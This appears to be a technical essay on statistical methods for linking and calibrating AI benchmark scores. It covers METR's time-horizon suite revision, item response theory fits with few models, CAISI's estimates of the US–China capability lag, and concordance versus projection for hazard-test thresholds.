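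Let d be the true difference in difficulty between the versions and s the standard error of the adjustment. Leaving the scores alone gives a squared error of d², and adjusting them gives s² on average, so adjusting is better when d is larger than s. But the analyst has only an estimate of d, and chance tends to make it too large, because its square averages d² + s². The analyst should therefore adjust only when the estimate exceeds about 1.4 times s.

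In the running example, the mean link has an error of 1.2 points with thirty models, so the analyst should adjust for an estimated difference of 1.7 points or more. With seven models, the error is 2.5 points and the cut-off is 3.6. The 10-point difference is far above both cut-offs, so it is worth correcting even with seven models. An estimated difference of 3 points would justify an adjustment with thirty models but not with seven. If the thirty models are related and count as only ten, the error is 2.1 points and a 3-point difference is borderline.

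Skipping a needed adjustment would be bad for safety because it would understate a new model's ability. For example, a new model that scores 60 on Y would seem weaker than an old model that scored 65 on X, even though 60 on Y corresponds to 70 on X.

The same comparison applies at each score separately. The new version may be harder for weak models and easier for strong ones even when the average difference is zero. The identity link and the mean link would then give the same result, and both would be wrong for frontier models.

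A developer can also make the versions more alike by changing fewer tasks at a time. *An Alternative Data Collection Design for Equating With Very Small Samples* (Puhan, Moses and colleagues, 2008) proposes dividing a test into small sets of items, each covering the full range of content. Every edition includes one extra set that does not count towards the score, and in the next edition that set replaces one of the old ones. Examinees who take one edition have already answered every scored item in the next, so the tester can link the two before anyone takes the new one. With five scored sets, successive editions share four fifths of their scored items. An AI developer could add tasks this way with little extra work, though it would not help if all the tasks leaked at once.

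### METR's change of task suite

METR changed the test it uses to measure time horizons, and few models took both versions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve for the chance of success against the time the task takes a human expert. The 50 percent horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

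In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports that it revised 53 tasks, removed 15 of the original 170 and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the agents, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

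Costa fitted the seven-system link between these versions by least squares, using base-2 logarithms, so that one unit is a doubling of the horizon. On this scale, a slope of 1 means that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206, and leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. If the true slope were 1.206, a test with seven systems would have only a 63 percent chance of detecting that it differs from 1 (the test's power).

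However, there are more common models, because METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on version 1.0. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn them, they needed a different scaffold, or they were far from the frontier when they came out. METR's announcement gives both horizons for seven of the 14. The table's figures for the other seven are METR's published horizons, rounded to the minute.

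| Model | Horizon on 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon on 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 22 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | 41 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
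| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

All nine models with old horizons of 41 minutes or less have shorter horizons on version 1.1, and all five with old horizons of 56 minutes or more have longer ones. A slope above 1 produces this pattern.

The seven pairs in METR's announcement give a slope of 1.26, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.45, whereas Costa reports 1.206. Costa may have used a different set of seven pairs, or later figures for the same ones, since the data date from August and METR had corrected a mistake that affected its measurements in March. The slope of 1.26 also depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4, and without them it falls to 1.03.

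Fitting all 14 models also gives a slope of 1.26, but with a narrower interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Dropping every version of GPT-4, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, lowers the slope only to 1.23, and adding GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR re-estimated in February, raises it to 1.27. By Costa's method, 14 models give 80 percent power to detect a departure of about 15 percent from a slope of 1. With seven models, the departure would have to be 25 percent, while somewhat fewer than 30 models would be enough to detect one of 10 percent. The case for a slope above 1 is considerably stronger than it was with Costa's seven systems. However, all 14 models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they provide no evidence about other developers' models.

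METR's growth rates are consistent with this slope. If two models one doubling apart on version 1.0 are 1.26 doublings apart on version 1.1, progress should look about 1.26 times as fast on the new version. METR found that horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on version 1.0 and every 131 days on version 1.1, a ratio of 1.26. The comparison is not fully independent, because most of the models are the same. The slope matters because someone who joined the two series without a link could mistake part of the change in the test for faster progress.

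### Does the analysis hold up?

Least squares produces a projection, which works in only one direction. If we predict the old horizons from the new ones and invert the fitted line, the slope is 1.29 instead of 1.26. The symmetric linear link has a slope of 1.28. The choice of method matters little here because the logarithms of the old and new horizons correlate at 0.99. With the running example's correlation of 0.9, the two regression slopes would differ by more than 20 percent.

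Random error in the old horizons also flattens a least-squares slope, because some models with long old horizons were merely lucky. Costa acknowledges that the method treats the old horizons as exact. The true slope equals the estimated slope divided by the share of the variance in old horizons that reflects real differences. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction, a standard error of about half a doubling. If errors of that size were independent on the two versions, the true slope would be about 1.36.

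But independent errors that large would scatter the 14 models around the line by about 0.8 of a doubling, and the models scatter by only 0.32. Most of the error must therefore be shared between the two versions, as one would expect, since version 1.1 kept 155 of the old tasks, 102 of them unchanged. A model that happens to be good at those tasks gets a longer horizon on both versions. This shared error pulls the slope towards 1, but only by a few hundredths here. Neither independent nor shared error can explain why the slope is above 1, and correcting for either would raise it slightly.

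The shared tasks are a bigger problem for the confidence interval. They make the two versions agree more closely than two separate sets of tasks would, so the scatter understates how far off a link to a wholly new suite could be. All 14 models also took the same 73 new tasks, so testing more models cannot reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. If METR had happened to add tasks that were unusually hard for weak models, every weak model's time horizon would have fallen and the slope would have risen.

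The METR data also show why the analyst has to consider the top of the scale when choosing a method. The new horizons are 20 percent shorter on average, a difference about twice its standard error, so under the rule for adjusting, the analyst would choose a mean link over no adjustment. For GPT-5, the mean link would turn 138 minutes into 111, but METR measured 214. The identity, which leaves the figure at 138, would have been closer, and the linear link, at 172, closer than either. But for Claude Opus 4.5 the linear link gives 442 minutes, and METR measured 320. The circle arc cannot be used, because a time horizon has no highest possible value.

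### Whether the two versions are equated

The two versions do not meet the conditions for equating. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this slightly changes the quantity it estimates. A different mix of tasks could still measure the same broad ability, but the versions also differ in reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on version 1.0 and 2.3 times on version 1.1.

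The testing conditions changed too, but that probably had less effect. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either. METR attributes most of the change between versions to the tasks and to noise between runs.

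The link is best described as a calibration in Linn's broad sense, since the versions differ in both difficulty and reliability. It can put the two series on roughly one scale, but a two-hour horizon on version 1.0 is not interchangeable with a two-hour horizon on version 1.1. For most purposes METR didn't need a link, because it retested the models. For its long-run trend, however, it joined the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series without adjustment. This is an identity link for the weakest models, even though the horizons of the models just above them fell by a third to more than half on the new version. The linear link would cut GPT-3.5's horizon from 36 seconds to about 10, but there is no direct evidence for either figure because no model with a horizon below five minutes has taken both versions.

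## Calibration: fitting one scale to many tests and few models

METR had two versions of one test and could rerun its models on both. An institute that wants to compare models across several years has dozens of tests, and most models have taken only some of them. Linking every pair of 38 tests would take 703 links, many of them based on two or three models that took both tests. Calibration fits all the results at once and places every test and model on one scale, so an analyst can compare two models that never took the same test.

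### How the fit works

The data form a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in every filled cell. The one-parameter IRT model gives each row an ability θ and each column a difficulty b. One way to estimate these numbers is joint maximum likelihood, which starts from rough guesses and repeats two steps until the values stop changing. The first step holds the difficulties fixed and adjusts each model's ability until the predicted number of items it solves equals the actual number. The second holds the abilities fixed and adjusts each item's difficulty until the predicted number of models that solve it equals the actual number. Because only differences between θ and b matter, the analyst must also choose a zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

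Empty cells drop out of both counts, so the table can have gaps, as long as enough common models still connect the tests. Simple averages are unreliable when there are gaps. An old model that averages 80 percent on easy tests looks better than a new one that averages 60 percent on hard tests, whereas the fit accounts for difficulty. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that IRT recovers the true order of models from sparse tables where averaging fails. Outside language tests, however, its data were simulated from an IRT model, so IRT was guaranteed to suit them and may fit real models' results less well.

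In the running example, suppose that all tasks within a test are equally hard. The thirty models average 50 percent on X, so their average ability equals X's difficulty. They average 40 percent on Y, so Y's difficulty is 0.41 logits higher. A new model with 80 percent on X is 1.39 logits above X's difficulty and therefore 0.98 above Y's, so the logistic curve predicts a score of 73 on Y. The linear link gave 70 and the circle arc 73.5. Like the circle arc, the logistic curve joins 0 to 0 and 100 to 100. Its standard error at this score is about 1.0 point, compared with 2.7 for the linear link, because the one-parameter model assumes that ability has the same effect on both tests and estimates only the difference in their difficulty.

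### How well a few dozen models locate an item

Suppose we knew every model's ability exactly and only had to find the difficulty of one item. A model's answer tells us most when the outcome is uncertain. If p is the chance of success, the answer carries information p(1 − p), and the standard error of the difficulty is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If all N models have the same chance, that is

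SE = 1 ÷ √(N p(1 − p))

| Examinees | SE in logits if half solve the item | SE in logits if 5 percent solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 35 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

With 35 models, the 95 percent interval for the difficulty of a middling item extends 0.66 logits either way. A model with an even chance of solving the item could appear to have a chance anywhere from 34 to 66 percent. Estimates for hard items are less precise, because an item that 5 percent of models can solve would be solved by only one or two of the 35. If no model solves an item, its estimated difficulty increases without limit. On a hazard test, the hard items are the tasks that only the most dangerous models could do, so the scale is least precise where a safety decision is most likely to depend on it.

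In practice the analyst has to estimate the models' abilities too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated this with 25 to 1,000 models and 100 items. The error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models. In a companion simulation, the error in the abilities fell with the square root of the number of items, so reducing both errors takes more models as well as more items.

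Recording the probability a model gives to the right answer, instead of only whether it answered correctly, provides more information per model. In the simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. But the simulations assumed that both types of record have the same average. In real data for the knowledge test MMLU, 22 models had both types, and the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. Many developers also do not release probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no simple probability to record.

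Leaderboards of open-weight models ease the shortage, but their model counts can mislead because many entries are related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted MMLU's 14,042 items to 1,000 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. These included 869 distinct models, which covered only 50 combinations of base family and size. According to the paper, this repetition doesn't harm the item estimates. That would be true if related models' answers were independent after accounting for ability, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share wrong answers more often than models from different companies. If each of the 50 combinations counted as one examinee, the standard error for an item of medium difficulty would be 0.28 logits instead of 0.06. The true standard error is probably between these figures, and a thousand entries are still far better than 35.

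### Why more items do not replace models

A benchmark's difficulty is the average difficulty of its items. Even a thousand items cannot make up for a lack of models, because a model's answers are not independent given its ability. Models have strengths and weaknesses that cover a whole benchmark. A model trained heavily on competition mathematics, for example, does better on every mathematics test than its general ability predicts. All the items in a test share that deviation, so averaging over them does not remove it.

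Let τ be the standard deviation, in logits, of such deviations from one model to the next. With N unrelated models and n items that about half of them solve, the benchmark's difficulty has a squared standard error of

SE² = τ² ÷ N + 4 ÷ (N n)

Adding items to the benchmark shrinks only the second term, so an error of τ ÷ √N always remains. The table assumes that τ = 0.5 and that the abilities are known.

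| Items in the benchmark | SE with 7 models | SE with 35 models | SE with 350 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 285 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 14,042 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Increasing the number of items from 285 to 14,042 barely reduces the error in any column. A program that ignores τ would miss this, because it would treat the data from 35 models and 1,000 items as 35,000 independent answers. It would report an error of 0.011 logits, when the actual error is 0.085, eight times as large. The error is larger still if the models are related. If the 35 models come in seven families of five and half the variance of the deviations is shared within each family, they count as fewer than 12 independent models, and the error that adding items cannot remove rises to 0.15.

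The same limit applies to the running example, where models deviate from the link by 6.7 points. If each test has 400 tasks, luck on individual tasks can account for at most 3.5 of these points. The squares of independent errors add, so at least 5.7 points would remain even if both tests had unlimited tasks. The standard error of linking at the average score would then fall from 1.2 points to 1.0, as it would with eleven more unrelated models and no extra tasks.

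A similar distinction applies to a single score. Suppose a model solves 24 of 30 problems on every attempt and fails the other six every time. Its score of 80 percent is exact for those 30 problems, but as an estimate of the share of similar problems it could solve, it has a standard error of 7.3 points, because another 30 problems might have suited the model better or worse. NIST AI 800-3 (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates inference about fixed items from inference about a population of items. Calibrating a scale requires the same choice about models, between describing those in the data and generalizing to others. Larger benchmarks give a better estimate for the population of items, but if the scale is to hold for models outside the data, the error τ ÷ √N applies even when the items are fixed.

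### CAISI's eight-month lag

The best-known use of such a scale is to measure the gap between Chinese and American models. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that this Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI fitted the one-parameter model, which it chose for its simplicity and strong predictions, to results from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. It also standardized the agents' scaffolds and computing budgets.

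Each 200-point increase on the scale means triple the odds of solving a task, so one logit is about 182 points. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 28 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, with an interval of about the same width, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI says V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, but it gives no interval for that lag. It also fitted straight trend lines to each country's frontier models.

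We convert an error in points to months by dividing it by the number of points the frontier gains each month. CAISI doesn't state that rate, but we can estimate a range from its scores. If GPT-5 scored 800, the same as V4, then the frontier gained 460 points in the about eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 58 a month, and 199 points in the about six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, or 33 a month. At those rates, V4's interval of 28 points equals between two weeks and a little under a month of progress.

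That interval is probably too narrow for the purpose, because it seems to cover only chance on individual tasks and leave out τ. CAISI does not explain how it calculated the interval, but such chance would produce one about this wide. Two of V4's benchmarks alone, SWE-Bench Verified with 489 tasks and CTF-Archive-Diamond with 285, would give 29 points under the formula for independent answers, ignoring CAISI's weights.

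The scores clearly show such deviations. Under the one-parameter model, Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead overall, should beat V4 on every benchmark. V4 scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks CAISI lists for it: FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. In log-odds, the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of about 0.6 across the nine benchmarks, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.4. Part of that spread is chance, because the mathematics tests have only 30 to 58 problems. A τ of 0.5 is therefore somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

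With that value and nine equally weighted benchmarks, V4's position has a standard error of about 30 points from its deviations alone. Comparing V4 with another model, such as GPT-5, adds that model's deviations, so the 95 percent interval for the difference is about plus or minus 84 points, or 1.5 to 2.5 months. By this estimate, a lag of eight months is clearly different from zero, but not from six or ten months.

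An error in a benchmark's difficulty cancels when comparing two models that took the same benchmarks, because it raises or lowers both equally. It doesn't cancel when the models took different benchmarks, which is common because newer models often haven't been run on the old tests. A benchmark whose difficulty is estimated from 35 models has an error of about 15 points with τ at 0.5, or one to two weeks of progress. If only seven models connect it to the older tests, the error is 34 points, and the old part of the trend can shift by up to a month relative to the new part.

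The choice of benchmarks has a much larger effect. On the tests that DeepSeek reported itself, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. So the same model is about two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another. In response to the suspicion of selective testing, CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and that two of them were not public, so V4 could not have trained on the answers. V4 did fall well behind Opus 4.6 on both, with 44 percent against 60 on PortBench and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2. But it was just as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. Committing early also only rules out choosing tests by their results, and the tests could still happen to suit one country's models.

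A test that both models nearly ace gives little information about which is better, whatever its weight. That information depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions a model answers correctly. For V4, p(1 − p) was below 0.04 on the tests of mathematics, its strongest domain, where it scored 96 or 97 percent, and 0.25 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where it scored 46 percent. Ignoring the spread of difficulty within each test, abstract reasoning therefore affected V4's final position about seven times as much as mathematics did, although CAISI gave the two domains equal weight.

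*China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article in the technology news outlet The Decoder, disputes the trend more than the lag. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The article suggests that CAISI has a political agenda but offers no evidence that politics affected the fit. Two indices built on different benchmarks could disagree this much without either being biased. A widening gap is also harder to establish than a gap, because it depends on the difference between two slopes, each fitted to a small number of frontier models.

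Two months later, CAISI changed its method in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. The assessment again used 35 models, but with 15 benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-2 is not among those it describes. It fitted a separate scale for cyber tests and began the trend lines with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that reasoned before answering. It also drew a 95 percent band around each line to show how far the line could move given the scatter of the frontier models around it. The band is an improvement, but an error that all the models share, such as a misplaced benchmark, would move the line without widening the band. CAISI counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability exceeds that of every earlier model from its country, which favours models whose estimates are too high by luck.

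The report compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 on overall capability and with Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber. It doesn't state a lag in months, but these dates imply about six months overall and four on cyber. The six-month figure doesn't show that the gap has narrowed from V4's eight months, because the two figures come from different scales, and the later scale apparently lacks a test on which V4 did badly.

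The report also shows why it matters whether a standard error covers only the items tested or similar items in general. GLM-5.2 scores 39.3 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond with a standard error of 2.9, which is what the usual formula gives for 285 independent tasks. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on 41 flaws in a web browser's engine, it scores 21.4 percent with a standard error of 0.9. If that error covered such flaws in general, GLM-5.2's scores on the 41 would need to have a standard deviation below 6 points. More likely, it covers only the variation from running the same 41 again. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) plots ExploitBench results for a later model with 95 percent intervals, but the bars in the GLM-5.2 report show standard errors and are about half as long. A reader who compares the two charts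 by eye would misjudge the precision of one of them.

### The Rosetta Stone model

CAISI runs the tests itself and has the result for every task. Most outsiders have only published percentages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale from these. The team came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. Its equation predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

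score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model with C equal to D should score 50 percent. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks. Unlike the one-parameter model, this equation lets the slope differ between benchmarks.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. On average, each benchmark had scores for 35 models, and each model had scores on seven benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, which often don't. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues used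 the highest, which favors models tested in more settings.

The fit minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty, of strength 0.1, that discourages extreme values. This leaves the scale's zero point undetermined, as in any IRT fit, and also its unit, since halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The frontier gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so an error of 0.1 in a capability equals about two months of frontier progress.

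Using percentages instead of single answers gives one number per model on each benchmark, so a model's deviation on a benchmark shows up as a gap between its predicted and actual scores. A fit to single answers can wrongly count 14,042 items as 14,042 independent pieces of evidence about a benchmark. However, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, using percentages makes the weights depend on how someone grouped the questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence.

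Models from the same developer tend to deviate from the predictions in similar ways. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several do worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Shared deviations like these lower the effective sample size. If most of the models with scores on a new programming benchmark are Claude models, the fit will underestimate how hard the benchmark is for other developers' models. Still, a single capability explains much of the variance in scores, averaging 71 percent for benchmarks with more than 25 models and 81 percent for those with more than 40.

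The fit is least reliable for new, hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it somewhat overestimates their difficulty, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve. Suppose GPT-5 scores 2 percent on a new benchmark with a slope of 4. The equation then gives a difficulty of 3.62. A difficulty half a unit higher would predict a score of 0.3 percent, which misses by less than 2 points, while one half a unit lower would predict 13 percent, which misses by 11. The squared miss is about 40 times larger for the lower difficulty, so the fit heavily penalizes placing the benchmark too low and barely penalizes placing it too high. The slope adds more uncertainty, since a slope of 2 would give the same 2 percent with a difficulty of 4.60. At the frontier's rate of progress, the two difficulties are almost two years apart. Scores from stronger models would resolve the uncertainty,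 but only once the benchmark is no longer new.

Ho and colleagues set the length of each error bar on the published chart by moving one capability or difficulty until the total misfit rises by 5 percent. The bars show which values the data constrain only loosely. They aren't confidence intervals, and they don't give a probability that the true value lies inside. With 1,324 scores and about 250 estimated values, a 5 percent rise would correspond to about seven standard errors if the scores' errors were independent and the other estimates stayed fixed. The bars might be far too wide under those assumptions, but neither one holds.

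How far the scale can be trusted depends on the question. Ho and colleagues tried to use it to detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. In simulated histories, the method usually detected such a change within two to three months if it affected all models. But in histories with no change, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, it found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just under the threshold for an alarm. Given the rate of false alarms, this result alone is weak evidence. METR's time horizons show a similar change at about the same time, which makes it more credible, though both results rely on many of the same models.

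### Which results survive small or clustered sets of models

The same table of answers can give different scales depending on the estimation method. Joint maximum likelihood, the two-step procedure above, has a flaw that psychometricians call the incidental parameters problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids the method because each model added to the data brings a new ability to estimate, so the item estimates never settle on the right values. AI tests have many items but few models, so by symmetry the ability estimates are at greater risk. With only two models, the method doubles the distance between them. If the first alone solves 75 tasks and the second alone solves 25, the first has three times the second's odds of solving a given task, a lead of 1.1 logits, but the method gives 2.2. With N models, the method stretches distances by a factor of roughly N ÷ (N − 1), so the exaggeration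 falls to 17 percent with seven models and 3 percent with 35. It would hardly change a lag measured in months, because it stretches the gap and the yearly progress alike.

The usual solution is marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that abilities follow some distribution, typically a bell curve, and averages over it instead of estimating each test taker's ability together with the item parameters. A bell curve may be close to right for thousands of students, but the abilities of thirty-five AI models may form a cluster of old models and a cluster of new ones, with one leader far ahead.

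Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They generated artificial answers under three IRT models, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Since they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them over 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values; variational inference, which approximates the distribution of those values faster; and a neural network. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable model rankings and single-item results when there were few models or their abilities were far from a bell curve.

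AI benchmarks are too large for the methods that cope better with few models, so testers are pushed towards the methods that cope worst. Predicted scores are probably safer than rankings or item difficulties, because they are still right when a model's ability and the item difficulties are all estimated half a logit too high. Almost any method will also put two models in the same order if their abilities are far apart. Close rankings at the top are doubtful, as are claims about particular items, such as that one hazard task is harder than another.

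Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the neural method in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. It estimates four numbers for each item: the difficulty, the slope, the chance of guessing right, and a ceiling on even the best model's chance of answering correctly. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticizes the method for giving single best estimates with no measure of uncertainty, and adds an approximate one. With a few dozen models the uncertainty must be large, since the method estimates each item's four numbers from a few dozen right or wrong answers. Even the slope alone is hard to estimate. If 35 models have abilities spread with a standard deviation of one logit, the slope estimate for an item of average difficulty with a true slope of 1 has a standard error of about 0.45, so it could easily come out at 0.3 or 1.7.

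This supports CAISI's choice of the one-parameter model, which assumes that every item has the same slope. But that assumption is false. In the MMLU data that Takayama and Shimizu assembled from about 6,500 models, the average slope was twelve times higher for questions on high-school government and politics than for those on high-school mathematics, and 121 of the 270 mathematics questions did not separate strong models from weak ones at all. A tester with 35 frontier models can't measure such differences, but could borrow the slopes from the larger set of open-weight models if the items behave the same way for frontier models.

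## Concordance and projection between tests of different things

Calibration assumes that all the tests measure the same ability. That assumption can easily fail for hazard tests, for instance when one measures finding software flaws and another measures exploiting them. No single conversion between the scores is then correct for every purpose. An analyst can match models by their standing on each test, which gives a concordance, or predict one score from the other, which gives a projection. The two conversions differ most for the strongest and weakest models.

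### Same standing or best prediction

In the running example, a model that scores 80 on X is two standard deviations above the average. The concordance matches this to the score two standard deviations above the average on Y, which is 40 + 30 = 70. The projection multiplies the 30 points by the correlation of 0.9 and gives 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 67. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that would score 68 or more on Y, this model needs them according to the concordance but not the projection.

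The concordance converts 70 on Y back to 80 on X, but a projection can't be reversed in this way. Models that score 80 on X average 67 on Y, yet a projection from Y predicts only about 74 on X for a model that scores 67 on Y, because the models with that Y score are a different group and most of them score below 80 on X.

The gap between the two links widens as the correlation falls. The table uses the averages and spreads from the running example and varies only the correlation.

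| Correlation between X and Y | Concordance for 80 on X | Projection for 80 on X | Chance of scoring 68 or more on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 67 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 61 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 55 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 70 | 49 | 11% |

The chances in the last column allow for the scatter of individual models around the prediction and for the error in a line fitted to thirty models.

Hazard measures can have correlations in the lower half of the table. *FUSE* (2026) divides dangerous capability into three dimensions: knowing hazardous material, getting past a model's refusals, and producing harmful instructions that someone could use. In one of its evaluations, the correlations among the three across models ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. At those values, the projection for a score of 80 would be between 50 and 57, while the concordance would still be 70.

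For a decision about one model, projection is better than concordance because it estimates what that model would score. With a correlation of 0.9, the model's predicted score is 67, just below the threshold of 68, but the model still has a 44 percent chance of reaching the threshold. A developer that wants to miss few dangerous models should act on that chance rather than the predicted score alone, for example by running test Y on any model with more than a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold.

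Projected scores are a poor way to screen many models at once because they vary less than real scores. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 percent of models would score 70 or more on Y. With a correlation of 0.9, only 1.3 percent would have a projected score that high, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 3 in 100,000 would. The concordance would flag the right share of models, but with a correlation of 0.5, about four in five of those models would score below 70 if they took Y.

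A rule based on projections also gives developers a reason to report a test that is only loosely related to the hazard. A weaker correlation moves the projection closer to the average, so a strong model is less likely to appear to cross the threshold. To prevent this, a regulator would have to name the test or set a minimum correlation, and the estimate of the correlation would have to be trustworthy.

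### Why correlations between AI tests come out high

Across a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, a data set that runs from small, old AI models to large, new ones will show a strong correlation between almost any two tests of capability, because the newer models do better on both.

Suppose each score in the running example is the sum of a model's general strength and a part specific to the test. A correlation of 0.9 then means that general strength has a standard deviation of 14.2 points and each specific part has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Among models whose general strength varies half as much, the correlation would be 0.69, and among models whose general strength varies a quarter as much, it would be 0.36. The tests are the same in all three cases, and the models deviate from the link by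 the same 6.7 points. This deviation describes the tests better than the correlation does, so an analyst should report both. The leading models in a given month are a narrow group, so X may be a poor guide to which of them is best at Y, even if the two tests correlate at 0.9 overall.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models with public weights ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge. Model rankings often correlated as strongly between capability benchmarks of different concepts as between those of the same concept, so a high correlation between two capability tests is poor evidence that they measure the same thing. Safety benchmarks often correlated weakly even when they claimed to measure the same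 concept, and a concordance between two such benchmarks would match largely unrelated standings.

A test's name can mislead an analyst choosing another test to link it to. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A link from BBQ to a reasoning test might therefore predict better than a link to another bias test.

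With few models, one exceptional model can create a correlation by itself. If nine models have unrelated scores on X and Y, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, and a tenth model is 40 points ahead on both, the correlation across the ten will be about 0.86. That correlation reflects only the gap between the tenth model and the rest.

Correlations from small sets of models can also change greatly when more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, gives two examples. The correlation between one safety measure and the knowledge test MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for twenty. The rank correlation between two measures from different safety tests went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with eighteen. Chance could easily explain the second change, because the 95 percent interval for a correlation of −0.64 among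 seven models runs from about −0.94 to 0.22. Chance is a less likely explanation for the first change, because the interval for 0.85 among nine models runs from 0.43 to 0.97. The first nine models probably differed systematically from the later ones, for example by having a wider range of general strength.

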